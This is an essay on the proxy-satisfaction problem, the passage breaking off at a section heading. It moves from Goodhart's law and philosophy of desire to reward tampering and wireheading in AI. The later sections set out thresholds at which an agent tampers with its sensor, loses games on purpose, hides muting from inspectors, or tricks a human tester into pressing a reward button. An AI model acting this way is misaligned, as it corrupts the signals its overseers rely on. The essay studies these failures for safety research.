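# The proxy-satisfaction problem: acting on the signal of a concern instead of the concern

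## The difference between a concern and its signal

The proxy-satisfaction problem arises when an agent tracks some state of the world through a signal, then secures a good signal without changing that state. A familiar example in AI research is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its designers cannot reward it directly for the cleanliness of the office, only for what its sensors detect, so they reward it for seeing no messes. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out that such a robot might simply close its eyes. It might also cover the mess with something opaque, or hide from the staff so that they cannot tell it about new kinds of mess.

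People do similar things. Someone who dreads a diagnosis avoids the doctor, and a tired householder takes the battery out of a shrieking alarm. Philosophers ask whether a desire aims at its object or at relief from the desire itself. Psychologists ask whether people who help a sufferer want to end the suffering or only their own distress at seeing it, and economists have repeatedly seen official targets go wrong. "Proxy-satisfaction problem" is a descriptive label, not an established term. The sources use the terms "proxy failure", "wireheading" and "tampering", whose meanings can vary from one source to another.

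In this report, a *concern* is a state of the world that an agent, or its designer, wants to bring about or prevent, such as a clean office. A *signal* is the reading, feeling or score that the agent uses to track the concern, such as the robot's count of visible messes. The *channel* is everything between the two: the line of sight across the room, the lens, the software that picks out a mess, and the calculation that turns the count into a reward. A *proxy* is any quantity that someone pursues in place of the concern because it usually correlates with the concern.

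### Gaming and tampering

Amodei and colleagues also describe designers who notice that, under ordinary conditions, the robot's success at cleaning is proportional to the bleach it uses. They reward it for using bleach, and the robot pours bleach down the drain. The meter measures bleach use accurately, but bleach use was only correlated with cleaning. This is *gaming*, which means scoring well on an intact signal by means that do not serve the concern. The robot that closes its eyes is instead *tampering*, which means changing the channel so that the signal no longer reports the concern.

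The division follows *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), which limits tampering to an agent's improper influence on the process that produces its reward and excludes gaming. The paper then splits tampering by where it happens. An agent can tamper with its reward function, the rule that turns observations into the number a learning system learns to increase, for instance by overwriting the program that computes the reward. It can also tamper with the information about the world that the rule takes as input. Closing the eyes is sensor tampering, a kind of input tampering. The opaque cover can fairly be read as input tampering too, because the camera still works but the robot has blocked its view of the mess.

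One test for tampering with the reward function depends on the designer's assumptions. The designer assumes, often without saying so, that the agent will not edit the reward function's program or doctor the feedback that trains it. The designer hopes that under these conditions the reward will, at least eventually, match the intended one. The agent tampers if it influences the reward function by making one of these conditions fail.

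Other writers use broader categories. Amodei and colleagues put the bleach and the closed eyes together under "reward hacking". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define their term as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, which covers both the robot with its eyes shut and a student who copies another's homework. The narrower usage is useful because the remedies differ. Designers can write a better rule to stop a robot pouring bleach down the drain, but a better rule doesn't help if the robot covers its camera, because the rule is still applied to a picture with no mess in it. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, make the general point that an agent that can reach its own observations or its own reward may corrupt them even if the designers have specified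 the reward function perfectly.

### A leak and an alarm

Suppose a pipe leaks and sets off an alarm. Repairing the pipe costs 10 and stops both the leak and the noise. Muting the alarm costs 1 and stops only the noise. One agent values a silent alarm at 20. Another values a dry floor at 20 and cares about the alarm only as evidence of whether the floor is dry.

| | Repair | Mute | Mute, with a chance p of a penalty L |
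|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that values silence | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 19 − pL |
| Agent that values a dry floor | 20 − 10 = 10 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 − pL |

The agent that values silence mutes the alarm. The other agent makes the repair, and if it could not, it would let the alarm ring (worth 0) rather than pay 1 to mute it. But both get exactly 10 from a repair, so an observer cannot tell from a long record of repairs which agent made them. If muting cost more than 10, both would call the plumber every time.

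If a landlord inspects the house, catches a muted alarm with probability p, and imposes a penalty L for it, muting is worth 19 − pL to the silence-valuing agent. Repair is worth 10, so the agent still prefers muting as long as pL is below 9. With a one in ten chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 90 before the agent prefers repair. With a penalty of 180, muting is worth only 1, so the agent repairs the pipe and the floor is dry.

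The penalty changes what the agent does without changing what it values. Silence is still worth 20 to it and a dry floor nothing, so muting is worth 19 again once the inspections end. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to hide the muting. If it can spend 2 more on a subtler method that cuts the chance of detection to one in fifty, the expected penalty falls to 3.6 and muting is worth 13.4, more than a repair. An agent that values a dry floor would make the repair without inspections. Much of the dispute about real agents, human and artificial, is over which row of the table describes them.

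### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about signals that become unreliable under pressure came out of British monetary policy. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls studying, as an economist at the Bank of England, how much money people hold at given incomes and interest rates. In 1970 the relation looked quite stable, and the Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, which ended in 1971. The relation then broke down. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for.

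Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of regime. Banks now competed for deposits by offering better rates, to the point where some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Similar relations became unreliable in most developed countries in those years. He was struck that the worst breakdown almost always involved whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

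Goodhart turned the observation into a joke in a footnote for a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". *Goodhart’s law* (2018) credits the best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern in 1997. Goodhart says there that he based his footnote on limited empirical observation, with no deeper analysis. He adds that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may let manipulation pass when they notice it.

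Goodhart's law describes an outcome but not the mechanism that produces it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, using the term "regulator" for someone who has a goal and acts on a measure of it. The basketball examples here come from Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

- *Regressional*: whoever selects for a high score also selects for the error in the score, so the tallest recruit is probably not the best player.
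- *Extremal*: very high scores may occur only in conditions where the old relation no longer holds, as with the tallest man on record, who needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal*: the regulator's own action breaks the tie between measure and goal, like someone who takes up basketball in order to grow.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with goals of its own, causes the collapse, as when hopeful players lie about their height.

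Removing the signal falls under two subtypes of the causal variant. In the first, which Manheim and Garrabrant call intermediary intervention, the regulator fixes some variable on the path from goal to measure, for example by covering a camera or muting an alarm. In the second, metric manipulation, the regulator sets the measure directly, like a teacher who alters grades. In both cases, the measure stops carrying information about the goal, while the goal itself may be unaffected. The same acts count as adversarial when someone other than the regulator performs them. For example, a caretaker who earns a bonus for every quiet night might mute the owner's alarm to get it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of case a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

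Garrabrant's post gives a way to recognise the causal variant, which is that it disappears if you only select cases where the measure is already high, without doing anything to raise it. If you choose houses whose alarms are silent, most of them will be dry, but if you silence an alarm yourself, you learn nothing about whether the floor is dry. The post's human example is a person who avoids the doctor because hearing no bad news usually goes with being well, though Garrabrant was unsure whether that is what such people are really doing. He could think of no good example from AI, and expected AI systems to avoid such errors easily.

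Later writers on AI were more concerned, and they disagree about the label. Krakovna and Kumar's *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019) places all tampering under causal Goodhart and gaming under extremal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves "adversarial" for a system that actively manipulates its proxy. The disagreement seems to be more about standpoint than fact. Someone who sees the machine as the designer's instrument will call a covered camera causal, while someone who sees it as having its own ends will call it adversarial.

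The variants also leave open how bad the result is. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. When pursuing the proxy makes the concern worse, the result is called *proxy failure*. For example, muting an alarm does nothing to the pipe itself, but it leads to damage later because nobody hears the alarm.

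### Wireheading and the barometers

An agent is *wireheading* when it takes control of its own reward or measurement instead of doing what these were meant to track. Majha and colleagues trace the term to experiments that Olds and Milner reported in 1954, in which an electrode directly stimulated a rat's brain. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats quickly became addicted to pressing the button that switched on the current, and forgot to eat and sleep. The word itself may be newer. A reader commenting on Stuart Armstrong's *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019) credits it to the science-fiction writer Larry Niven, around 1970, but gives no source. Both accounts could be right if the experiments inspired the term and Niven coined it.

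What wireheading means is less clear for a machine than for a rat. In a later post, *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), Armstrong tried to define it. On his definition, an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure that goal, and this interference stops the channel from measuring it. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing measured.

Armstrong's test case is an AI that controls the weather and is rewarded for raising air pressure. The AI is wireheading if it rewrites its internal reward counter, threatens the people who decide what the counter receives, or rigs every barometer in the world to show high pressure. Armstrong also counts it as wireheading if the AI builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, even though the barometers then correctly read the pressure around them. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon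 dioxide would be a catastrophe and would surely miss the point of the task, which was presumably pleasanter weather for people. But it would not be wireheading, because the AI would be acting on the same scale as its goal instead of confining itself to the instruments.

If the domes grow and merge until a single dome covers the Earth, the pressure is higher everywhere, and nobody would call that fiddling with the barometers. But no exact width separates manipulating the barometers from changing the pressure, because "narrow" compares the size of what the agent manipulates with the size of what somebody wanted, and sizes come in degrees. One commenter objected that the intermediate cases don't occur in practice, since no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. That may well be true of the machines people are likely to build, but it doesn't give the concept a sharp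 boundary, and Armstrong claimed only that ambiguous cases must exist.

Armstrong uses the same comparison of sizes to distinguish wireheading from Goodhart effects in general. Wireheading is only one way of pursuing a proxy. Schools that teach to the test also pursue a proxy, but they drill pupils in skills and facts much as teachers would anyway, so except in extreme cases they do not seize control of a narrow channel. Armstrong also considers a program that played the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* and scored points by circling through the same few targets instead of racing. He leans against calling this wireheading, since hitting targets is most of what that small world contains. He thinks the term starts to fit if the same circling happens in a city-building game, where the score stands for taxes, population and much else.

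The boundary depends on what somebody wanted as well as on size. Armstrong's earlier post describes an AI whose reward depends only on whether a human tester presses a button to show that the AI is behaving well. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it, which looks like plain wireheading. Armstrong then supposes that the tester is a meddlesome government inspector whom the researchers want out of the way. The researchers want the button pressed by whatever means, so the AI has done its job, though its software and behaviour are the same in both versions. Similarly, if the leak is in a shed that the owner will demolish in the morning, and the owner only wants a night's sleep, muting the leak alarm is the right thing to do.

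Everitt and colleagues' test has the same dependence, because applying it requires knowing which conditions the designer was counting on. To call an act tampering, an observer must therefore first identify the concern from something other than the act itself.

A concern is harder to tell apart from its signal when the agent and the judge are the same person. Another of Armstrong's readers suggested that a heroin addict is wireheading only by other people's standards, because to the addict it feels like getting what he wants. Armstrong mostly agreed, but replied that addicts sometimes prefer not to have heroin, and that he himself, though hooked only on the news, had done things he did not want to do before, during or after doing them.

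## Whether wanting something is wanting relief

In the example of the leaking pipe, one agent wants the alarm to stop and another wants a dry floor, though both may call the plumber every time. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that a desire is for whatever ends the discomfort that drives it, which leaves little room for this contrast. If he was right, a householder who mutes the alarm and then sleeps soundly has got what he wanted, even if the pipe is still leaking.

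### Russell's theory

On the ordinary view, as Russell describes it, desire begins with something imagined. A person pictures rain and wants it, and any discomfort or action follows from the wanting. Russell thought this "radically mistaken" and put the discomfort first:

1. A sensation or other mental occurrence is uncomfortable. By this Russell means only that it sets off movements that tend to bring it to an end.
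2. These movements form a "behaviour-cycle", a series that tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless death, an accident or a new cycle interrupts it.
3. The result ends the cycle, and the animal normally goes quiet for a while.
4. That result is the "purpose" of the cycle, and the animal "desires" it for as long as the cycle lasts.

Russell concludes that the basic element in desire is "a push, not a pull", with an impulse driving each step of the behaviour. A hungry animal is restless, sniffs about, goes where it has often found food, eats, and then perhaps lies down to sleep. It can do all this without having food in mind. Similarly, a bird building its first nest can't be working towards chicks it has never seen.

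Russell's theory is attractive because it covers animals and people in the same terms and relies on evidence an observer can get. People judge what a dog wants by watching what it does and what makes it stop, and Russell saw no need to consider the dog's supposed thoughts.

Russell's account also explains how people can be wrong about what they want. A conscious desire is a desire plus a true belief about what will end the discomfort, and only experience can show what will. People are rarely wrong about hunger because everyone has had practice satisfying it, but people with little experience of satisfying erotic desire are often wrong about it. Russell's longest example is a jilted lover with wounded vanity. His impulse is to take revenge, but he thinks himself too civilised for that, so he feels an aimless restlessness and decides that he wants to travel round the world. The wish is real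 enough that he goes, but the trip disappoints him and leaves him restless. When he hears that someone has jilted the woman in turn, he begins to find the tropical islands delightful.

Russell also noticed something close to the proxy-satisfaction problem. People want things that are beyond their power, such as universal admiration, and get much of the satisfaction by "the much easier operation of believing" that they have them. He called this a desire for beliefs rather than facts, and thought that it never completely removed the original discomfort. His theory can therefore distinguish wanting a thing from wanting to believe that one has it, but only by how much relief each brings. If the belief brought complete relief, he could not say, under his definitions, that the person had wanted anything more.

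Russell's definition has an awkward consequence for desires about distant things. Suppose a mother is anxious about her son at sea. His safe arrival does not end her restlessness until she hears about it. A telegram would end it, and so would a convincing forgery. By Russell's definition, she wanted the news, or the belief that the news gave her, and her son's safety mattered only as the usual cause of such news. This leaves no difference between the concern and its signal, because whatever quiets the agent counts as the concern.

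### The punch

Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had studied under Russell, objected to this kind of theory in a single sentence. On such a theory, if he wanted to eat an apple and someone took away his appetite by punching him in the stomach, "then it was this punch that I originally wanted". Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, and Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, both trace the sentence to page 64 of the 1975 English edition of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Remarks*. Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, credits it to the *Philosophical Investigations*, from which he also quotes a milder remark about wanting an apple. Wittgenstein does not name Russell in the sentence, but Griffin has little doubt that Russell is the target, since Wittgenstein makes the same point in the *Blue Book* and refers there to *The Analysis of Mind*.

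Wittgenstein's alternative is that a desire specifies its own object. He compares a wish to a proposition. The proposition that it is raining determines what would make it true, whatever the weather is. In the same way, a wish for an apple determines what would fulfil it, so nobody has to wait and see what calms the person down. Baumann describes the relation between a desire and its object as internal on this view, meaning that it is part of what makes the desire the desire it is. For Russell the relation is external and causal, and experience might show it to be quite different from what anyone supposed.

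*Fulfilment* means that what was desired happens. *Relief* means that the discomfort that came with the desire ends, whether or not what was desired happens. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. In Baumann's example, Annie wants a ham sandwich, eats one, and is as hungry as before, so she has fulfilment without relief. If she has to settle for a cheese sandwich and it leaves her perfectly content, she has relief without fulfilment. Russell's theory can't describe either case this way. He would have to say that Annie was wrong about wanting ham in the first case, and that she had wanted cheese all along in the second.

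Russell might have agreed, since he thought people were often wrong about their desires, and Annie may really have wanted only something to eat. The punch is harder to explain this way, because it is implausible that the man with the apple wanted a blow to the stomach, however much he deceived himself.

Baumann notes that Wittgenstein neither spells the point out in detail nor offers a full account of his own, and Russell's theory explains more about why desires move people to act. But we can accept Russell's observation that people can be mistaken about what they want without accepting his definition of desire, because Wittgenstein's view also allows for such mistakes. The jilted man can want revenge without knowing it, and revenge is then the object of his desire even if going to Tahiti would calm him sooner.

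### Whether Russell had a reply

Griffin argues that Russell had no good reply and should have foreseen the problem, because he had used the same argument against William James in 1913. James held, roughly, that an idea of one's dog counts as knowledge of the dog if it leads, through a chain of experiences, to the dog itself. Russell imagined setting out to look for his dog in the next street and accidentally falling into a coal-cellar, into which the dog had also fallen. He would have found the dog, but he could hardly claim to have known where it was. James needed to distinguish intended from unintended results, and Russell doubted that James's theory could do so. Griffin changes the example so that the dog is not in the cellar. The fall still ends the search, so Russell's 1921 theory implies that he wanted to fall into a coal-cellar.

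One defence of Russell depends on Wittgenstein's punch being painful. The punch replaces hunger with a new discomfort, so there is no quiescence, and Russell could call it an interruption. This defence doesn't cover the pill Shaw mentions, which simply erases the desire to eat. Someone who swallows it is calm afterwards, though their stomach is still empty, so Russell would need some other reason to deny that the pill was what they wanted.

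Russell's definition of a behaviour-cycle seems to offer an answer, since it refers to the result that the movements *tend* to cause, and looking for apples does not tend to end in a punch. Griffin replies that this assumes an observer can already tell which movements are apple-seeking. To work out how often a kind of behaviour ends in a certain way, the observer must first know which cases belong to that kind. But on Russell's theory, cases belong to a kind because of how they usually end, so neither can be established before the other.

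Even if that circle could be broken, incompetence would still be a problem for the theory. Griffin gives the example of a police force whose efforts tend to end with the criminals getting away. The theory implies that the police desire this outcome, which may be true of some bad police forces but surely not all of them. People who searched for the elixir of life never found it, and no way of grouping their efforts would reveal a tendency to succeed.

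Russell might also have called the punch an accident, which he defined as purely physical laws intervening to cause mechanical movements. But physical laws operate in everything an animal does. Griffin imagines a man whose bottle slips through his fingers and smashes. The bottle falls the same way whether he lost his grip or let go on purpose, and behaviour alone won't show which. Russell says that when an animal falls off a cliff, its centre of gravity moves as it would if the animal were dead, but much the same is true of a bungee jumper, who meant to jump.

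It is no easier to detect when a new cycle has interrupted an old one. Someone goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none left, and eats an apple instead. One would ordinarily say that she gave up one aim and took up another, but that uses the goals to tell the two cycles apart, and Russell has to identify the cycles before he can find the goals. Asking what she would have done if there had been bananas would help. Psychologists use much the same device when they offer people who witness someone else's suffering an easy way to leave. Griffin thinks, however, that Russell could not have accepted this appeal to merely possible behaviour, because it conflicted with the naturalism of his later philosophy.

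Russell was not a strict behaviourist, so he could have appealed to the feeling of discomfort itself. A cycle would then be complete when its discomfort stops, and interrupted when a stronger discomfort eclipses it. Griffin objects that a hungry animal running from a predator probably feels no hunger, so its hunger seems to have stopped rather than been eclipsed. Russell could hardly reply that the hunger continues as an unfelt sensation. Wanting a banana would also have to feel different from wanting an apple, which Griffin finds incredible.

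Adding a mental image of the object doesn't save the theory either, and Russell rejected that kind of account anyway. A fugitive might picture a policeman, hide in the shadows and drive through red lights, and stop all of this when a real policeman appears, but that doesn't mean he wanted to be caught.

Griffin's case against the definition is convincing. It shows that we can't infer what a desire was for from the event that ended it unless we have an independent way to tell whether the desire was satisfied or ended for some other reason. It leaves open how often people want relief, which is a factual question about particular desires.

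### Baumann's reconciliation

Baumann agrees with Wittgenstein about what a desire is for, but thinks Russell was partly right too. He first separates three things that can happen to a desire. It can merely cease, as when someone gives up on having spaghetti carbonara tonight. It can be fulfilled. Or it can be satisfied, by which Baumann means that behaviour set off by the discomfort leaves the person feeling pleased or relieved.

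Under this definition, the punch brings only cessation. The definition also excludes lucky relief, such as a falling branch scratching an itchy elbow, because the person's own behaviour did not cause it.

The repair handles the case of the unexpected punch, but it fails if the hungry man causes his own relief without eating. Suppose hunger makes him restless, and the restlessness sends him to the medicine cabinet for Shaw's desire-erasing pill. His discomfort caused the behaviour and the behaviour caused the relief, which is the causal history the repair requires. The repaired theory therefore implies that he wanted the pill, even if he went to the cabinet only because the shops were shut and he couldn't get an apple. This case is like the muted alarm, and it matters most for the proxy-satisfaction problem. Baumann doesn't rely on the repair to save Russell's account of content, which he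 thinks probably can't be saved.

Baumann's reconciliation concerns what people believe about their desires. "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me!" sounds paradoxical, at least if it means that the apple won't be satisfying in any way. Baumann compares it to the philosopher G. E. Moore's famous sentences, such as "It's raining, but I don't believe it". He concludes that a rational person who believes she wants something also believes that getting it would satisfy her to some degree. The reluctant drug addict is an exception because he irrationally believes both that he wants the drug and that, all things considered, it won't satisfy him.

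This version does avoid the punch objection. Someone who thinks she wants an apple expects an apple to satisfy her, but she needn't think she wants everything that would end her hunger. The man at the medicine cabinet can know that the pill would end his hunger and still want the apple. But this version avoids the objection only by giving up Russell's definition, since fulfilment alone now determines what a desire is for.

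Baumann doesn't take the natural further step of treating relief as evidence of what someone wanted. On this view, the jilted man's gloom in the tropics is a reason to doubt that he wanted to travel. Relief is then a signal in the report's sense, and it can mislead like any other. A person's contentment after a meal is some evidence of what she wanted, because contentment usually follows from getting it. Her contentment after taking the pill is not, just as an alarm's silence is not evidence of safety after someone has muted it.

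The link between wanting and expected satisfaction also looks weaker for desires about things a person won't experience. Someone who wants her estate to go to charity after her death can say "I want this, but I won't be there to feel satisfied" without sounding paradoxical. Baumann could answer that she still finds the outcome worth choosing, and he does once describe a wish's fulfilment as satisfying "or choice-worthy". But judging an outcome worth choosing differs from expecting relief, and if that judgment is enough for the link, little of Russell's contribution remains.

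### Losing a desire

If relief is not what satisfies a desire, getting rid of a desire should normally be a poor substitute for fulfilling it, but in some cases it doesn't seem poor at all. Shaw discusses Tom, who wants to eat, loses the desire and goes to bed. His desire doesn't seem to have been frustrated. If he had lost his appetite and then eaten to please his host, his earlier desire wouldn't seem to have been satisfied either. The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley concluded that some desires are neither satisfied nor frustrated but cancelled, and proposed a more complicated theory of desire to allow for this.

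Shaw thinks the puzzle arises because "satisfied" can mean either that what the person wanted is true or that the desire ended normally. The desire to eat ends normally when it is ended by food and the bodily processes that produce fullness. "Normal" refers to what appetite is for, not to what usually happens, so an appetite that mostly went unfed would still have the same normal ending. When Tom eats to please his host, it is true that he eats, but his desire can't end normally at dinner because it had already ended before he sat down. With an insatiable appetite, the person is eating, as he wished, but the desire doesn't stop.

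This gives Russell's theory a standard it lacked, by which the punch and the pill are the wrong sort of ending, but the standard comes from biology and not from the behaviour-cycle. It also fits appetites much better than other desires, and Shaw argues for it mainly with appetites in mind. The mother wants her son to be safe just as much the day after his ship docks, and no process like digestion would normally end that wish.

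Derek Parfit, whose work prompted this debate, described some desires as implicitly conditional on their own persistence, such as a whim to go swimming when the moon rises. He contrasted these with desires such as wanting someone's life to go well. Shaw suggests that the difference is whether a desire still gives anyone a reason to act after it ends. Once the whim has passed, nobody has any reason to make sure the swim happens. But if Alice wanted a particular David Bowie song at her funeral, her executor has some reason to play it, even though Alice no longer wants anything. Shaw does not try to explain why some desires still provide reasons after they end.

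A different proposal, in *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, divides desires by whether they draw a person towards something or away from it. The paper is about well-being, or how well a life goes for the person living it. Its main examples are a strong aversion to being covered in ants and a strong attraction to appearing on television. The scores below are illustrative and compare each outcome with not having the desire at all.

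| | Gets what he wants | Does not get it | Has no such desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants not to be covered in ants | +1 | −5 | 0 |
| Wants to appear on television | +5 | −1 | 0 |

Someone who dreads ants and never meets any is hardly better off than someone who doesn't mind them. If he were, people could improve their lives by learning to dread remote disasters. This holds even when the dread is strong. A man half-awake from a nightmare may mistake the tickle of his sheets for insects and vividly want to be free of them. There are no insects, so his wish is fulfilled, but he is no better off than if he had never had it. Any pleasure or gratitude he feels when he fully wakes is a separate benefit. The paper concludes that getting what attracts us is good for us and getting what we are averse to is bad for us, but merely avoiding what we are averse to adds nothing.

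The philosopher Wayne Sumner had doubted that the distinction between aversion and desire matters, since the same weather would satisfy an aversion to rain and a desire for a dry afternoon. According to the paper, however, dread and delight are different attitudes even when the same weather would suit both, and they affect a person's well-being differently.

If that is right, losing a pure aversion is as good for a person as having it satisfied, and much better than having it thwarted. Losing an attraction, however, means giving up a possible gain. According to the paper, the Buddhist idea that people would be better off without desire is plausible if it concerns aversion.

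Pain seems to fit this very well. A person with a headache wants to be rid of a state of her own, so a drug that stops the pain both fulfils her wish and relieves her. Russell quotes the neurologist Henry Head, who distinguished pain, a sensation like heat or cold, from the discomfort that usually goes with it. A drug that left the sensation but stopped her minding it would end her wish to be rid of it without fulfilling that wish, and she would probably have little to complain about. But pain can also be a signal. If she has broken her ankle and wants to walk again, the drug only removes the signal of the injury.

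The mother's fear for her son is also an aversion, but the scores are misleading in her case. If she took a pill that made her forget him, her dread would vanish and she would move to the column for people with no such desire. As far as that dread is concerned, she would be as well off as if he had come home, even though he might still drown. The scores measure how her life goes for her, and the paper simply assumes that the desires in its examples count towards the desirer's own well-being. But she wants her son to be safe, and the pill does nothing to make him safer, whether we describe her as dreading his death or hoping for his return.

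While she still cares about him, she has every reason to refuse it, just as the agent that values a dry floor won't pay to mute the alarm. If she took it anyway, she would feel no regret, but only because she could no longer remember whom she had been worried about.

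## The case that a capable agent takes over its reward signal

Unlike the mother offered the pill, an agent that aimed only for a high reading on an instrument would have no reason to refuse a false reading. Some AI researchers argue that reinforcement learning, a standard way of training machines to act, gives agents this kind of aim, and that a sufficiently capable agent will take control of the instrument.

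In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions and receives observations of its surroundings along with a number, the reward. It learns from experience how its actions affect later rewards and picks those it expects to bring the most total reward. A chess-playing agent might get 1 for each win and −1 for each loss, without needing to be told what good play is. The theory assumes that the agent can't act on whatever issues the reward. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that this assumption fails for a general-purpose agent, because the computer that stores its rewards is part of the environment it can act on.

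### A sensor that always reads 1

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple model of the problem. A state s is the condition of the world after the agent has acted, including the condition of the agent's own sensors. The true utility function u* gives each state the value it really has for the person the agent works for. An observer, such as a chess judge, looks at the state and issues the number u*(s). The agent doesn't see this number directly. It sees

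r = d_s(u*(s))

where d_s, the *delusion function*, describes what happens to the number on its way to the agent. If the sensors work properly, d_s changes nothing and r equals u*(s). If the agent has altered its sensor to read 1 whatever the judge reports, d_s turns every number into 1. The subscript shows that the delusion function belongs to the state. Since the agent's actions change the state, they can change the delusion function too.

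The agent values an action by multiplying each reward it might see, in each state the action might lead to, by its probability and adding up the results. The true value u*(s) affects this sum only through the rewards the agent expects to see. Suppose a chess agent expects to win 60% of its games and lose the rest. It could instead neglect the game, lose it, and try to fix its sensor at 1, with a 90% chance of success.

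| | Expected true value | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Play the game | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Fix the sensor and lose | −1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

With these payoffs, the agent will tamper with its sensor whenever tampering is more likely to succeed than playing is to win. Skill at chess therefore makes tampering less attractive, and an agent that won 99% of its games would tamper only if its method worked more than 99% of the time. But few tasks can be won that reliably, and a sensor that always returns the maximum gives at least as much reward as any honest performance. Everitt and Hutter expect the reward scheme to work for a moderately intelligent agent, which will simply try to win, and to fail for one intelligent enough to realise that it can modify its sensors.

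A toy version had twenty states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensors: an accurate one, one that reversed the sign of every reward, one stuck at −3 and one stuck at 3, the highest reward available. The agent could go to any state, and it always picked one with the sensor stuck at 3. This confirms the algebra but little more, because the programmers had provided the stuck sensor and told the agent how that sensor worked.

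An agent that treats reward as evidence of what people value, instead of as the thing to maximise, can still have a use for a false reading. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, such an agent has two hypotheses about a chess game. It thinks, correctly, that losing is probably bad, but it leaves a one in three chance that losing is good.

| | Probability | Value of a neutral position | Value of a loss |
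|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

On its present beliefs, a loss is worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent should prefer the neutral position. But it can also lose deliberately and fix its sensor at 1. After losing and seeing a reward of 1, it will conclude that losing is good, because the other hypothesis predicted −1. It values the plan by the beliefs it will hold afterwards, so the plan is worth 1 and the agent loses on purpose. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent gives every action exactly the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser. They also propose a limit on its actions that removes the incentive to tamper with the sensor, which learning values from a signal does not remove by itself.

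A reward maximiser would enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers pleasant delusions to anyone willing to become useless to the real world. The machine has been used to illustrate the difference between maximising reward and maximising the value of states.

### The delusion box

Everitt and Hutter took the delusion function from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). In that paper, a *delusion box* is any mechanism between an agent and the rest of the world that lets the agent rewrite everything it observes. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a small program, which the box applies to the next observation before passing it on. At first the box passes everything on unchanged.

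Ring and Orseau studied four agents modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI considers every computable world consistent with its experience and gives more weight to simpler ones. No real computer could run it, but it is useful for asking what an agent would do if it were not limited by intelligence. According to GreaterWrong's short reference page *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

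The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum. It may not be sure that it has a box, so let P be the probability it assigns to having one, and let m be the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box has an expected reward of at least P. Leaving it alone has an expected reward of at most Pm + (1 − P), even if the agent would always earn 1 without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − m), if not sooner. If m is 0.5, being about 67% sure that it has a box is enough. If m is 0.9, the figure is about 91%.

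The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Its designers have defined the goal as a pattern in its observations, so the agent has the box produce the shortest pattern that qualifies. If the real goal takes ten steps and the fake takes three, using the box is the better choice if the agent thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that it has a box. The prediction-seeking agent, which scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, has the box produce observations that are easy to predict, which also blocks surprises from the real world.

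Only the knowledge-seeking agent is different. It tries to rule out as many of the worlds it might be in as possible. An observation it wrote itself doesn't help, because it would look the same in every world that contains a box. To tell those worlds apart, the agent has to let real observations through. Ring and Orseau conclude that an optimal agent of this type won't use the box consistently, and they suggest that it may be the best basis for a general AI. They argue most of this informally and don't prove it.

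Their suggestion doesn't help much with an ordinary task, since someone who wants a clean office doesn't want a robot that studies the mess. Seeking knowledge can also go wrong. Aslanides (2016) wrote *AIXIJS*, browser software that runs scaled-down variants of AIXI in small grid worlds. Two agents that sought unpredictable observations kept observing a source of noise and stopped exploring, though an agent with a different measure of what it had learned explored normally.

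The same software includes a demonstration of wireheading. An agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses rewards. Another tile modifies the agent so that everything it perceives afterwards carries the maximum reward. The agent plans six steps ahead, and it searches normally until the self-modification tile is within that range, then goes straight to it. Afterwards, Aslanides writes, the agent "loses interest in doing anything useful", because every action brings the same maximum reward.

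The agent headed for the tile without having tried it, so its model of the world must already have included what the tile would do. The demonstration shows how a planner behaves once it knows about such an opportunity, but not how an agent would discover one in a world where nobody had told it that its reward passed through a sensor.

### Learning where reward comes from

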